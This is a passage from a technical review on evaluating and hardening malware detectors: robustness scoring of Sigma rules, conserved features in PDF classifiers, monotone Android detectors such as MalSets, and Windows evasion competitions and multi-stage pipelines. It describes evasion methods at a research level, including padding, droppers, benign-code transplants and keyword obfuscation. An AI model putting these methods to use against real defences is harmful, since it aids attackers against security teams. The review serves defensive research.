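An automated calculator produces all three measurements. It extracts the log fields used by each rule written in Sigma, an open format for detection rules. It then looks up standard robustness and precision values in a scoring dictionary and compares the rule with the catalogue of implementations. This makes scoring fast and repeatable, but the scores can still be wrong. In the Cobalt Strike example, pipe names were at level 1 in one part of the rule and level 3 in another, although both parts used the same log field. A dictionary that scores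 by field alone would give both parts the same score. The precision values are also standard, but the real number of false alarms depends on what people on a particular network normally do.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examines 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. It concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of detection coverage. This finding supports measuring more than labels, but it doesn't establish whether rules with higher robustness scores are harder to evade.

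### Whether the scores are right

Expert scoring is practical because nobody has to write or run an attack. A team can score a rule before deploying it and see which condition makes it weak. Scoring robustness separately from accuracy also prevents the common mistake of assuming that a rule with few false alarms is hard to evade.

The levels are ordinal, so they don't show how much harder a rule at one level is to evade than a rule at another. Suppose one team has rules at levels 1 and 5, and a second team has two rules at level 3. Both teams average 3. If evading a rule took a minute at level 1, a day at level 3 and six months at level 5, the average effort would be about three months for the first team's rules and one day for the second's. Averages of levels are therefore meaningless without numerical costs like those Lowd and Meek used.

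Two experiments would show how far to trust the levels. In one, several analysts would score the same rules independently, and researchers would measure how much their agreement exceeded chance. In the other, skilled testers who didn't know the scores would try to evade rules at different levels, to see whether higher-scoring rules take more effort to evade.

The Center's guides and release announcements report neither experiment. The closest claim is in *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026), which covers a related method that ranks log sources on six metrics, including robustness. It reports that member companies validated the scoring and that an AI model reproduced the researchers' manual analysis, but it gives no figures for agreement. A model given the same instructions and background documents as the researchers could also reproduce their mistakes. *How does Endpoint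 Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* examines whether products that detect the same behaviour are labelled as covering the same techniques. A study of robustness levels could use the same design.

Even a correct score describes a rule under good conditions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense assumed in version 1.0 that attackers don't tamper with the logs, and warned that scores may change as tools and operating systems do. A rule may also be broken for ordinary reasons, and a high robustness score is useless if the rule never fires. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on industry research into 14,652 detections, of which 47% needed fixing.

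### Why the formulas don't fit a trained classifier

A detection rule specifies which signals it requires, but a trained classifier usually doesn't, because it combines many features into one score. The simplest kind of classifier adds up weighted features and flags a file if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose it uses three signals: a file name at level 1 with a weight of 2, tool-specific arguments at level 2 with a weight of 3, and an unavoidable behaviour at level 5 with a weight of 4. A malicious sample that has all three signals scores 9.

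| Threshold | Easiest way to evade | Score after the change | Highest level changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Change the file name | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | Change the file name and the arguments | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Change the behaviour and the file name | 3 | 5 |

The classifier is as weak as an AND rule at a threshold of 8 and as strong as an OR rule at a threshold of 4. At 6, its level is 2, which neither rule's formula would give. The features and their levels are the same in all three cases, so the classifier's level can't be calculated from the feature levels alone.

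A more general formula does cover these cases. Let S be any set of signals that the attacker could change to make the classifier label the sample benign, and let rᵢ be the level of signal i. Then

R = min over S of (max of rᵢ for i in S).

For an AND rule, changing any one signal is enough, so the result is the minimum of the signals' scores. For an OR rule, S must contain every signal, so the result is the maximum. But a classifier with hundreds of features has an enormous number of possible sets, and which ones work differs from sample to sample. Finding them requires running the classifier on altered samples, which gives up the main advantage of expert scoring.

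Unless the classifier is monotone, an attacker could leave all three signals unchanged and add benign content with negative weights until the score falls below the threshold, so even a level 5 behaviour could go undetected.

Experts also assign a level to each signal separately, but a single modification such as packing can change hundreds of features at once. A classifier with 500 features therefore doesn't take 500 times as much work to evade as a classifier with one. Some features don't have a clear level. For example, EMBER's hash function can assign two imported functions to the same position in the feature vector, and one may be much easier to replace than the other.

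Expert judgement can still help in choosing features before training, as the results for Gimenez and colleagues' 40 hand-picked features suggest.

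## Experiments on PDF documents and Android apps

An expert who scores a feature is predicting what would happen if an attacker tried to change it. For some features, researchers can test this directly by removing the feature from working malware and running what is left. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) did this with malicious PDF documents in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malicious function. Research on Android apps has mostly dealt instead with features typical of harmless software, which an attacker can add at will.

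### Four PDF detectors and one attack

A PDF file is mostly a collection of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Following the references from the file's root gives each object a path. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document.

Two of the four detectors in the study use these paths as features. SL2013 checks whether a file contains each of 6,087 common paths. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing, which leaves 961. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as the file's size, its author field and how often certain keywords occur. Tong and colleagues used the 135 PDFRate features that its developers had documented. One version kept the numerical values, and the other recorded only whether each value was zero. All four detectors used a support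 vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. On unmodified test files, all of them had an AUC of about 99.9%.

The researchers attacked these detectors with EvadeML, an existing realisable attack. It inserts, deletes and swaps objects at random, then runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. The variants with the best detector scores go into the next round, and the attack runs for up to 20 rounds of 48 variants each. Because EvadeML can delete objects, it has more options than an additive attack.

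The test used 100 malicious files. EvadeML failed to disguise 16 of them from SL2013 but only 2 from Hidost, even though Hidost's designers had merged the paths partly to make evasion harder. It also failed on only 2 files against the numerical version of PDFRate, but on all 100 against the yes-or-no version.

### How to find a conserved feature

For each malicious file in a sample, Tong and colleagues deleted one object at a time, rebuilt the file and ran it in a sandbox. If the sandbox no longer detected malware, they put an object from a benign PDF in the same place and ran the file again. They counted the path to an object as conserved only if deletion and replacement both stopped the malicious behaviour. The replacement test excludes paths where the file needs an object to stay malicious, but a harmless one is enough.

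The conserved features differed from file to file, so the researchers pooled them across all files, then dropped any feature that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in. For example, a path conserved in 10 files is kept if it is dispensable in 25 others, but if it is dispensable in 30, it is dropped along with any paths that depend on it.

Very few features are conserved. SL2013 has eight, Hidost has seven, and the version of PDFRate with binary features has four. Four of SL2013's conserved features lead to JavaScript. Another is /Pages, which is also common in harmless files, so it does little to distinguish malware.

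When the researchers used a standard statistical method to pick the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved features. It selects features that separate malicious from benign files in the training data, and some of those result from malware authors' carelessness. For example, a missing author name may be a good clue that a file is malicious, but an attacker can easily fill one in.

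The list also depends on the files and the sandbox. About 14% of the malicious test files didn't use JavaScript, so the JavaScript paths can't be essential to them. And if the sandbox misses an attack that still works, a dispensable feature will look conserved.

A classifier trained only on SL2013's eight conserved features resisted EvadeML on all 100 files. So did a classifier whose only feature was whether the file contains JavaScript. But at a false positive rate of 4%, the first missed 11% of unmodified malware and the second missed 14%. Both error rates are too high for practical use.

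### Retraining with real and simulated attacks

Tong and colleagues found a better use for conserved features, which was to constrain the simulated attacks they used in training. As a defence, they repeated adversarial training on newly modified samples until the attack produced no new ones or a set number of rounds had passed. They compared three attacks for use in this training.

The first was EvadeML itself, run on 40 malicious files that were not in the test. The second was a feature-space attack, which looks for the vector x that minimises

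f(x) + λ Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢᴹ)².

Here f is the detector's score, xᴹ is the vector of the original malicious file and λ is the penalty for each change. For yes-or-no features, the sum is the number of features changed. The third attack was the same, except that it couldn't alter conserved features. The table gives the share of the 100 test files that each detector still caught under attack by EvadeML.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained with EvadeML | Retrained with feature-space attack | Same, conserved features fixed |
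| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not defined |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

For the two structure-based detectors, the unconstrained feature-space attack approximated the real attack poorly. For instance, it could switch off the /OpenAction/JS feature and leave everything else in place. This produces the feature vector of a file whose attack no longer works, but the classifier still has to learn to label it malicious. That probably explains why retraining on such vectors also reduced detection of unmodified malware at low false positive rates. Holding seven or eight features fixed, out of hundreds or thousands, recovered most of the lost robustness and much of the lost accuracy.

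The researchers also tried fixing only the features that involve JavaScript, to approximate an expert's choice. SL2013 then detected all 100 files, more than it did with the full list, but Hidost detected only 53, fewer than with no features fixed. An expert's choice of features can therefore work very well for one feature set and badly for a closely related one.

### Why structure and content behaved differently

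The feature-space attack was good enough for PDFRate without any constraints. Tong and colleagues don't fully explain the difference, but another of their experiments may partly explain it. They used 376 working files from the Reverse Mimicry attack, which puts a malicious script inside a benign PDF. In some of these files, the script was at a path missing from SL2013's and Hidost's lists, so none of their features recorded it. The researchers suggest that structure-based detectors may be inherently difficult to harden for this reason.

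A keyword count covers the whole document. If an attacker moves a script within the file, several paths may change, but the file still contains one script. The attacker therefore has fewer ways to hide the script from PDFRate than from a detector that checks only certain places.

The researchers were surprised that the yes-or-no PDFRate scored perfectly, since the numerical version has the same features and caught only two files. A likely reason is that many small changes to a file no longer alter its features. Adding a tenth image to a document with nine raises the image count but doesn't change whether the document contains images. Retraining the numerical version with the feature-space attack also made it fully resistant to EvadeML, but its AUC fell to slightly below 99%, with most of the loss at false positive rates under 1.5%.

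Content features work only if the extractor reads the keywords correctly. The researchers wrote an attack that spells important keywords in an alternative notation, which PDF readers accept but this extractor didn't decode. The classifier that used only PDFRate's four conserved features then detected none of the resulting files. The files still contained the script that the attack needed, but the script's features had dropped to zero. Whether a feature is conserved therefore depends on the extractor as well as the feature, so a bug in the extractor can stop a feature from being conserved.

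### Attacks that the retraining left out

Retraining with EvadeML didn't protect detectors against other attacks, although it looks like the best defence of SL2013 in the table. Tong and colleagues tested the retrained detectors against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious sample. MalGAN can't remove features, so in that respect it is weaker than EvadeML. The detectors retrained with EvadeML caught 0% of the modified samples in most cases, while those retrained with conserved features fixed caught 100% in every case.

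The same thing happened with the keyword attack. The numerical PDFRate caught about 30% of these files after retraining with EvadeML, and 100% after retraining with the feature-space attack. The yes-or-no version caught 98% after retraining with its conserved features fixed, even though the attack had removed those features, because it had also learned to use other evidence.

EvadeML produces one style of modified file, and the classifier probably learned to recognise that style. The feature-space attack searches more widely because it doesn't have to build a file. A detector's result against the attack used to train it is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when that attack is realistic. The MalGAN result is also limited, because the researchers changed feature vectors and didn't build the PDFs. They argue that someone could, because the attack only adds objects.

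### Android detectors that learned to recognise harmless apps

Much of the Android research uses Drebin, a detector from 2014. It reads an app's compiled code and its manifest, which declares the app's permissions and components. Each permission, function call or web address it finds is a text string, which serves as a yes-or-no feature. A linear SVM then adds up the weights of the strings that are present.

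Lowd and Meek's analysis shows that an attacker can exploit this design by concentrating on the few features with the largest weights. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues responded by capping every weight during training. If no weight is larger than W, changing K features can't lower the score by more than K × W. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the capped version, Sec-SVM. If both gave a malicious app a score of 5 and the threshold were 0, an attacker would need to change at least two features to evade the ordinary SVM and at least ten to evade Sec-SVM.

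The experiments used 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones, with a white-box attacker who could add any feature and remove those in the compiled code. At a false positive rate of 1%, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's took fifteen changes to fall that far. On unmodified apps, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

Evading Sec-SVM takes more changes but is still possible. In another test, the attacker kept adding features common in benign apps until the malicious vectors looked much like benign ones. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning algorithm could separate the two at that point, and that the weakness lies in the features. They also trained a version on manifest features alone, which their attacker couldn't remove, but that version did much worse on unmodified apps.

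Cao, Badihi and colleagues (2020), in *On Benign Features in Malware Detection*, examined what Drebin had learned. They trained it on 13,126 apps from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 9,426 from the next two years. Its F1 was 96%, but its classifications often depended on whether an app had features typical of harmless software, such as code for notifications, error logs and account management, which malware authors seldom write.

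One such feature is a function that saves users from having to log in again. It appeared in 50% of benign training apps and 2% of malicious ones, and Drebin gave it the twelfth-largest benign weight. Adding that function alone made Drebin classify 127 of 4,404 detected malicious apps as benign. In another attack, which required no knowledge of the detector, the researchers combined each malicious app with a randomly chosen benign one. This added 39 features on average and reduced the detection rate from 94% to 67%.

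Their remedy, BClean, takes any feature that occurs in more benign than malicious training apps and divides its value by the difference between the two counts. The login function occurred in roughly 3,280 benign apps and 130 malicious ones, so its value falls from 1 to about 1/3,150. The SVM could then use the feature only by giving it a very large weight, which training penalises. With BClean, the detection rate was 93% on unmodified apps and 88% on the combined ones.

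But BClean only discourages the use of benign evidence, and an attacker who added about 140 common benign features still brought the detection rate below 50%. A monotone classifier would rule out benign evidence completely, but that usually means missing more malware, as Incer and colleagues found with Windows programs.

### Adding up evidence, or taking the maximum

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes MalSets, a monotone Android detector that loses less accuracy. It uses the same strings as Drebin but combines them differently.

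A linear model adds up one weight for each string in an app, and the first layer of an ordinary neural network does something similar with a list of weights for each string. In both, benign strings with negative weights can cancel out the effect of a suspicious string that is still in the app.

MalSets gives each string a list of 200 numbers, none of them negative, and for each position in the list it keeps only the largest value found in the app. If φⱼ(s) is the number in position j for string s, and S is the set of strings in the app, then

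rⱼ(S) = max over s in S of φⱼ(s).

If the attacker adds a set of strings o, the new value is the larger of rⱼ(S) and rⱼ(o), so it can't be lower than before. This follows an approach called multiple-instance learning, in which one bad item makes the whole collection bad.

Taking the maximum isn't enough, because the final layer, which turns these numbers into a score, can still give some of them negative weights. For example, if each list had only two numbers, the suspicious string might have (5, 0) and each benign string (0, 2). Adding benign strings would change the app's maxima from (5, 0) to (5, 2). If the final layer subtracted three times the second number from the first, the score would fall from 5 to −1. MalSets allows only non-negative weights in this layer. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the score would rise from 5 to 5.2.

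Herzog and colleagues tested these parts separately. With an unrestricted final layer, switching from the sum to the maximum cut the success rate of random additions from 91.9% to 46.9%, but a white-box attacker still succeeded 96.5% of the time. When they made only the final layer monotone in DeepDrebin, an older neural network that sums its evidence, the white-box attack still succeeded every time, and the network's F1 on unmodified apps fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

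A sum of non-negative numbers can replace the maximum without losing the guarantee, because the sum can't fall when the attacker adds more of them. A version of MalSets that used such sums also resisted every attack, but its F1 was 36.3%, compared with 38.4% for the maximum. This is probably because a large harmless app has many slightly suspicious strings, and their sum can be as high as the score from one piece of strong evidence.

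### Testing with code from benign apps

The experiment used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated from 2021 to 2024. About one in ten counted as malware, meaning that at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it. The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and chose settings using apps from the first half of 2022. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, the researchers retrained every detector with the correct labels for the 400 new apps on which its predictions were least certain.

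Herzog and colleagues modified the malware with a method that Pierazzi and colleagues had developed for Android. It takes a piece of code from a benign app, along with whatever that code needs to run, and transplants it into a malicious one. Each piece also adds side-effect features, so the attacker can't pick features one at a time. The researchers had 33,280 pieces from earlier work and a record of the strings each adds. They applied those recorded effects instead of rebuilding the apps, and allowed up to 100 pieces per app.

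Five attacks chose among these pieces in different ways. The percentages are average success rates against the most accurate unrestricted model, which takes the maximum but has an ordinary final layer.

- Blind Random adds pieces without any knowledge of the features (46.9%).
- Informed Random uses only pieces that add something the detector can read (54.1%).
- EvadeDroid tries random pieces and keeps those that lower the score (71.0%).
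- AdvDroidZero also uses the detector's scores, but with a structured search that includes changes to the manifest (31.7%).
- APG, the white-box attack, adds whichever piece lowers the score most (96.5%).

None of the five succeeded on any app that MalSets had detected. This follows from the proof, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The experiment is more informative about how much the guarantee reduces accuracy.

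### The trade-off in numbers

The table gives F1 in percent. In the last three columns, APG modifies every malicious app. In the third column, no modified app enters the training data. In the last two, modified apps can be among the 400 that analysts label each month. The attacker either stops modifying an app once the detector classifies it as benign, or continues until the detector is also confident enough that it probably won't select the app for labelling.

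| Detector | Unmodified apps | Modified, none in retraining | Modified and retrained, attacker stops early | Modified and retrained, attacker continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Maximum, unrestricted final layer | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| LightGBM | 38.1 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 5.4 |

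On unmodified apps, MalSets scores 9.7 points below the best unrestricted model. It also scores below DRMD, an existing detector trained by reinforcement learning, but above ten of the twelve older detectors in the comparison. The unrestricted model is nearly useless when every malicious app carries added code and the model has never trained on such apps.

With retraining, the unrestricted model recovers to 36.7 if the attacker stops early, and its gap to MalSets is about as small as the variation between training runs. If the attacker continues, the unrestricted model falls to 30.3, but DRMD scores 34.1, so MalSets leads the best alternative by about 4 points. These recoveries depend on analysts labelling 400 apps correctly every month. A team that can't do that would get results closer to those in the third column.

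The attack's success rate against the unrestricted model was 24.5% under both stopping rules, so it did not reflect the difference of more than 6 points in F1. The success rate excludes malware that the model misses even without the attack, so the lower F1 must come from more of these misses or from more false positives.

All of these F1 scores are low compared with the 96% that Cao and colleagues reported. One reason is that malware makes up only a tenth of the apps here, compared with half in their data. A detector that catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps has an F1 of 73% when half the apps are malicious and 59% when a tenth are. Detectors also lose accuracy as apps change, and this test covers the three years after the original training data ends.

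### Older monotone models

Herzog and colleagues also built monotone versions of older detectors. All of them resisted every attack, so they differ only in accuracy. The boosted trees are adapted from Incer and colleagues' model.

| Type of model | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 6.9 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 14.2 |
| Neural network that sums (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 24.4 |
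| Maximum, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 9.7 |

MalSets is 14.5 points more accurate than the next best monotone model in the table. The researchers say it gives up the least accuracy for security. This is true in proportion, since MalSets loses 20% of its F1 and the linear model loses 23%, but the linear model loses fewer points. Much of MalSets' advantage comes from its design, which was more accurate to begin with.

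The older detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 strings, which covers only 27% of the strings in a typical test app. MalSets instead uses a general text encoder, a model that turns any string into numbers, so it can also process strings that first appeared after training.

This matters more for a monotone detector, because it can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any benign app that contains all the strings it reads in the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues report that 32% of malware has such a benign counterpart with the 10,000-string list, 14% with a list of 100,000 and 3% when the detector reads everything.

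However, a monotone model that took the maximum over only the list of 100,000 strings, without a text encoder, had an F1 of 40.5%, slightly above MalSets. The boosted trees reached only 28.2% with the same list, so the way the model combines evidence seems to explain most of the improvement over older monotone detectors. The text encoder's clearer benefit is that MalSets better identified which of its verdicts were likely to be wrong, which helps when analysts can check only a few hundred apps.

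### What the Android results leave open

MalSets is a recent preprint, tested only on apps from Google Play. Google screens those apps, so the malware there may differ from what circulates elsewhere. The main text encoder dates from 2024, later than many of the test apps, which could have given it an unfair advantage. The researchers tried three older encoders in the unrestricted model and got similar or slightly better F1 scores. They also acknowledge that monotonicity doesn't protect the training data. An attacker who adds suspicious strings to harmless apps might make the detector less reliable after retraining.

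None of the five attacks involved removing features, which is the largest gap in the experiments. Herzog and colleagues say that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features, but their proof doesn't show this. If adding a string can never lower the score, then removing one can never raise it, and may lower it. Removing benign strings probably has little effect in practice, but hiding suspicious ones could have a large one.

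Attackers would have good reason to try removing features. When Demontis and colleagues attacked Sec-SVM, which gives benign features little weight, the best attack mostly removed features instead of adding them. Removal is harder to do safely, since a mistake can crash the app. It also has to be aimed at the detector. When the researchers disguised the malware's code with a commercial tool that doesn't target any particular classifier, detection stayed above 90% at a false positive rate of 1%.

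In principle, a monotone detector that used only conserved features would resist both kinds of change, because the attacker could neither remove the evidence nor outweigh it. Nobody in these studies built one for Android. The PDF detector with eight conserved features had high error rates, which suggests that an Android version might also be inaccurate.

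## Experiments on Windows programs

Ceschin and colleagues found that appended benign content misleads raw-byte models and that droppers mislead metadata models. Their evidence came partly from a public competition in 2019, in which contestants tried to get known malware past three detectors. They entered a second competition a year later. The detectors are now out of date, but the contests are still a useful comparison because contestants tried the same malicious files against detectors that used different kinds of features.

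### The competitions of 2019 and 2020

*Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) describes the first contest, which the security company Endgame ran. Contestants modified 50 malicious files from 21 families to evade three detectors: MalConv, its non-negative version, and a LightGBM model with EMBER features. They earned a point each time a detector classified a modified file as benign, for a maximum of 150. Each modified file had to stay under 5 MB and show the same malicious activity in a sandbox as the original. Ceschin and colleagues earned all 150 points.

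The researchers also tried one kind of change at a time. Appending random bytes to the file weakened MalConv most and LightGBM least. Adding more than 10,000 text strings from benign programs weakened all three detectors, probably because EMBER measures strings and byte values across the whole file. Copying header values from a benign program produced only six evasions, so LightGBM must have relied mostly on other features. A dropper with ordinary headers and sections worked much better, and the researchers combined it with appended benign data to evade all three detectors.

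The raw-byte detectors failed even though they were strongly biased towards calling files malicious. On the 448 program files of a clean Windows installation, MalConv wrongly flagged 71% and its non-negative version 88%, while LightGBM flagged none. Reducing the false positive rates of both raw-byte models to a usable level would require a much higher threshold, which would make them even easier to evade.

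Packing malware with UPX, a common open-source packer, made LightGBM more likely to detect it. LightGBM detected 67% of a sample of unpacked malware and 88% of the same files after packing. Unpacking malware that was already packed cut detection from 89% to 66%. The researchers suspected that LightGBM treated UPX itself as a sign of malware. They tested this only on malicious files, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmless packed programs the model would flag.

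*No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team again evaded every detector in the 2020 contest. Each feature family had its own weakness. Imports that the program never used were enough to mislead some models that weighted features by their frequency, and the raw-byte models failed when the attacker stored the malware in encoded form inside another file.

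In the lecture slides *Pick Two*, Demetrio attributes the weakness of raw-byte models to the heavy weight they give to places such as the DOS header and the empty space at the ends of sections. These do nothing when the program runs, so an attacker can overwrite them freely. EMBER's extractor discards most such changes, so models that use it resist these attacks better, but they too fail when the attacker inserts whole sections from benign programs.

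### What a control-flow graph leaves out

A disassembler typically builds a control-flow graph by starting at the program's first instruction and following every jump and call. If an attacker pads the program by appending bytes after the last section, no instruction leads to those bytes. The padding therefore adds no blocks or jumps to the graph, however much the attacker appends.

The graph changes when the attacker rearranges the code, and programs with many different graphs can do the same work. For example, if an attacker splits a block of ten instructions into two blocks of five and joins them with a jump, the program still carries out the same ten instructions in the same order, but its graph has an extra block and an extra connection. Enough changes of this kind can make malware resemble legitimate software.

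Ceschin and colleagues suggest using features that are harder to rearrange, and cite research on detecting malicious apps from the code inside their loops. This seems reasonable, since programs often do their main work in loops, but Ceschin and colleagues don't test the approach against an attacker who rewrites the loops.

### Tables and graphs on the same files

Graphs take longer to extract than EMBER's table of numbers, so they need to earn their cost. Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues, in *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations*, tested this in 2025 with four feature sets:

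- The static table consists of EMBER features.
- The static graph combines each function's control flow with a map of which functions call which.
- The run-time table records activity such as file access, registry changes and new processes.
- The run-time graph connects the system functions that a program calls, for instance when two calls share an argument.

LightGBM classified the tables, and graph neural networks classified the graphs. The researchers trained all four models on the same 9,508 files, half of them malicious. The familiar test set came from the same sources as the training data. The unfamiliar one contained 804 malicious files from a different repository and 804 benign files from a different software collection. The researchers also used UPX to pack part of the familiar test set, including benign files. The false positive rates below follow from their published accuracy and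 detection figures.

| Features | Detected, familiar | Detected, unfamiliar | False positives, unfamiliar | Detected, packed | False positives, packed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static table | 99.4% | 53.7% | 0.9% | 96.3% | 7% |
| Static graph | 99.3% | 53.9% | 1.5% | 100% | 94% |
| Run-time table | 99.3% | 41.4% | 0.4% | 86.1% | 1% |
| Run-time graph | 99.4% | 31.1% | 2.1% | 86.6% | 40% |

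The four perform almost equally well on familiar files. On unfamiliar files, even the best models miss nearly half the malware, and the run-time features do worse than the static ones. This ranking may not hold for other systems or feature designs, since Ceschin and colleagues cite an experiment on Linux programs in which run-time features were more accurate.

The static graph model caught every packed malicious file, but it also flagged 94% of the packed benign ones. From a packed file, the disassembler recovers mainly the small routine that restores the program, so malicious and benign files have similar graphs. The static table model did much better, although packing altered all but three of the features it used. Its false positive rate still rose from about 0.1% to 7%, which fits the bias that the 2019 contestants suspected. UPX is a mild test because it compresses programs but isn't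 designed to hide them from analysts.

The median extraction time was 0.027 seconds for the static table and 0.224 seconds for the static graph. The run-time features took 0.031 and 0.141 seconds, but only after three to five minutes of processing per file in the sandbox. The sandbox also failed to produce usable results for about 16% of the main malware sample, in some cases possibly because the malware detected the virtual machine. Bettaieb and colleagues compared only files that all four extractors could process, which is fair but leaves out the files on which run-time analysis fails completely.

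The robustness test used MAB-Malware, a public tool that learns which changes to a file lower a detector's score. The attack succeeded on 99.1% of the familiar malware that the static table model had detected, and on none of the familiar malware detected by the graph model. On unfamiliar malware, only six files evaded the graph model. But Bettaieb and colleagues built the attack against the table model, and most of its changes don't touch the code. The result shows that files altered to evade the table model rarely evade the graph model. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that a graph model would resist an attack designed for it.

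Retraining on the modified files gave the table model almost complete protection on familiar malware, but on unfamiliar malware it caught only 10.6% of the modified files that had evaded it before. Its accuracy on unmodified unfamiliar files also fell from 76.4% to 53.2%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The graph model's accuracy on the same unmodified files rose from 76.2% to 79.5%.

### A pipeline with three stages

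Bettaieb and colleagues mention SLIFER, a 2025 research pipeline that uses run-time analysis only on files that less computationally intensive methods can't classify. Several of SLIFER's developers also worked on the newer OBELISK pipeline, which Ponte and colleagues describe in their study of compound systems.

The SLIFER paper identified two practical problems. If the static stage has only one threshold, it can stop malware but can't clear a benign file, so every benign program goes on to the slow stage. Some files also crash the analysis. Labeling them malicious raises false alarms, but labeling them benign lets malware through.

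OBELISK starts with a list of hashes of known Windows files and 236 public signatures chosen because they raised no false alarms on the training data. The static stage uses boosted trees with EMBER features. The run-time stage uses Nebula, a neural network that takes reports from an emulator as input. The emulator imitates Windows closely enough for many programs to run.

To avoid emulating every benign program, the researchers gave the static stage two thresholds. If p is its estimated probability that a file is malicious, then

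- p ≤ δ means benign,
- p ≥ 1 − δ means malicious,
- anything in between goes to the run-time stage.

They tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. A file with p = 0.01 counts as benign at the highest δ but goes to the emulator when δ is 0.003. They also tested whether each model could learn from only the files that earlier stages hadn't classified, which saves training time.

| System | Can the static stage clear a file? | Files used to train the static model | Reports used to train the run-time model |
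| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Yes | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461, depending on δ |

### Detection and cost before any attack

Ponte and colleagues tested the systems on 17,495 malicious and 19,809 benign files, with each system's false positive rate set near 1%. OBV3 with the highest δ detected about 96% of the malware, almost as much as the best system. It was also the fastest to train, because its run-time model needed only 3,373 reports. The standard system, OBV1 and OBV2 each took at least 100 hours to train, and most of that time went into preparing data.

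The standard system took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. Signatures correctly settled about 13% of the test files, with very few false alarms. In the systems with two thresholds, the static stage settled about 80%. In the standard system, the run-time stage handled about 47% of the correctly classified test files. Most of these were benign programs that the static stage couldn't clear.

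On ordinary malware, the detection rate fell slightly as δ became smaller. More files went to the emulator, so the run-time model, which is less accurate than the static one, made more of the decisions. The extra analysis also took time.

### Attackers who know more of the pipeline

The researchers modified 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven types, by padding them or inserting sections from benign programs. They assumed four attackers:

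- One knows neither early stage and works against a public EMBER model.
- One knows the signatures but still uses the public model.
- One has a copy of the pipeline's static model but doesn't know about the signatures.
- One has both the signatures and the static model.

The researchers counted a file as evading a system if any attack available to the attacker succeeded. The share of modified files that also evaded the full pipeline increased with the attacker's knowledge.

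Much of this depended on the signatures, which lost most of their value once the attacker knew them. Before then, they stopped 75% of attacks. That is surprisingly high, because if signatures decided the result for 13% of all test files, they can have matched at most about 28% of the ordinary malware. Ponte and colleagues note that sections copied from benign programs sometimes match a signature, so some attacks were probably blocked because of the content they had copied. An attacker who used different filler might do better even without knowing any signatures.

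The standard system was the most robust against almost every attacker. OBV3 was the least robust, although its best version detected less than 10% fewer attacks on average than the standard system. With two thresholds, an attacker who gets p below δ evades the whole pipeline, because the file never reaches the emulator. This is easier when δ is higher, since the attacker needs a score below 3.7% at the highest δ but below 0.3% when δ is 0.003. However, OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust at intermediate values of δ, probably because very small values send too many files to the weaker run-time model.

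Failed attacks also made the system do more work. Modified files are larger, which slows feature extraction, and those that pass the first two stages trigger emulation. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could overload the system this way.

Their advice depends on how much time and computing power the operator has. If a delay of several seconds per file is acceptable, they recommend the standard system. If the operator has plenty of time for training but needs quick verdicts, they recommend OBV1 with a δ of about 0.003. OBV3 with the highest δ suits an operator with little computing power, but it loses the most robustness.

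### The run-time stage as a last line of defence

The run-time stage, which is meant to catch what the other stages miss, rarely stopped modified files that had passed the static stage. It helped only when its model had trained on the full set of reports. The version trained on 3,373 reports stopped almost none of the modified files.

However, none of the attacks targeted the run-time stage. Padding and unused sections don't change what a program does, so the emulator should produce much the same report as it does for the original malware. If Nebula classifies that report as benign, it would probably have misclassified the original malware too. The finding is therefore better evidence of Nebula's accuracy than of how easily an attacker can change run-time features.

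An attacker who targeted this stage would do at least as well, so Ponte and colleagues accept that their robustness figures are optimistic. They also didn't let the attacker optimise against the complete pipeline. With up to 500 queries per attack and 8.1 seconds of emulation per query, attacking a single file could take more than an hour.

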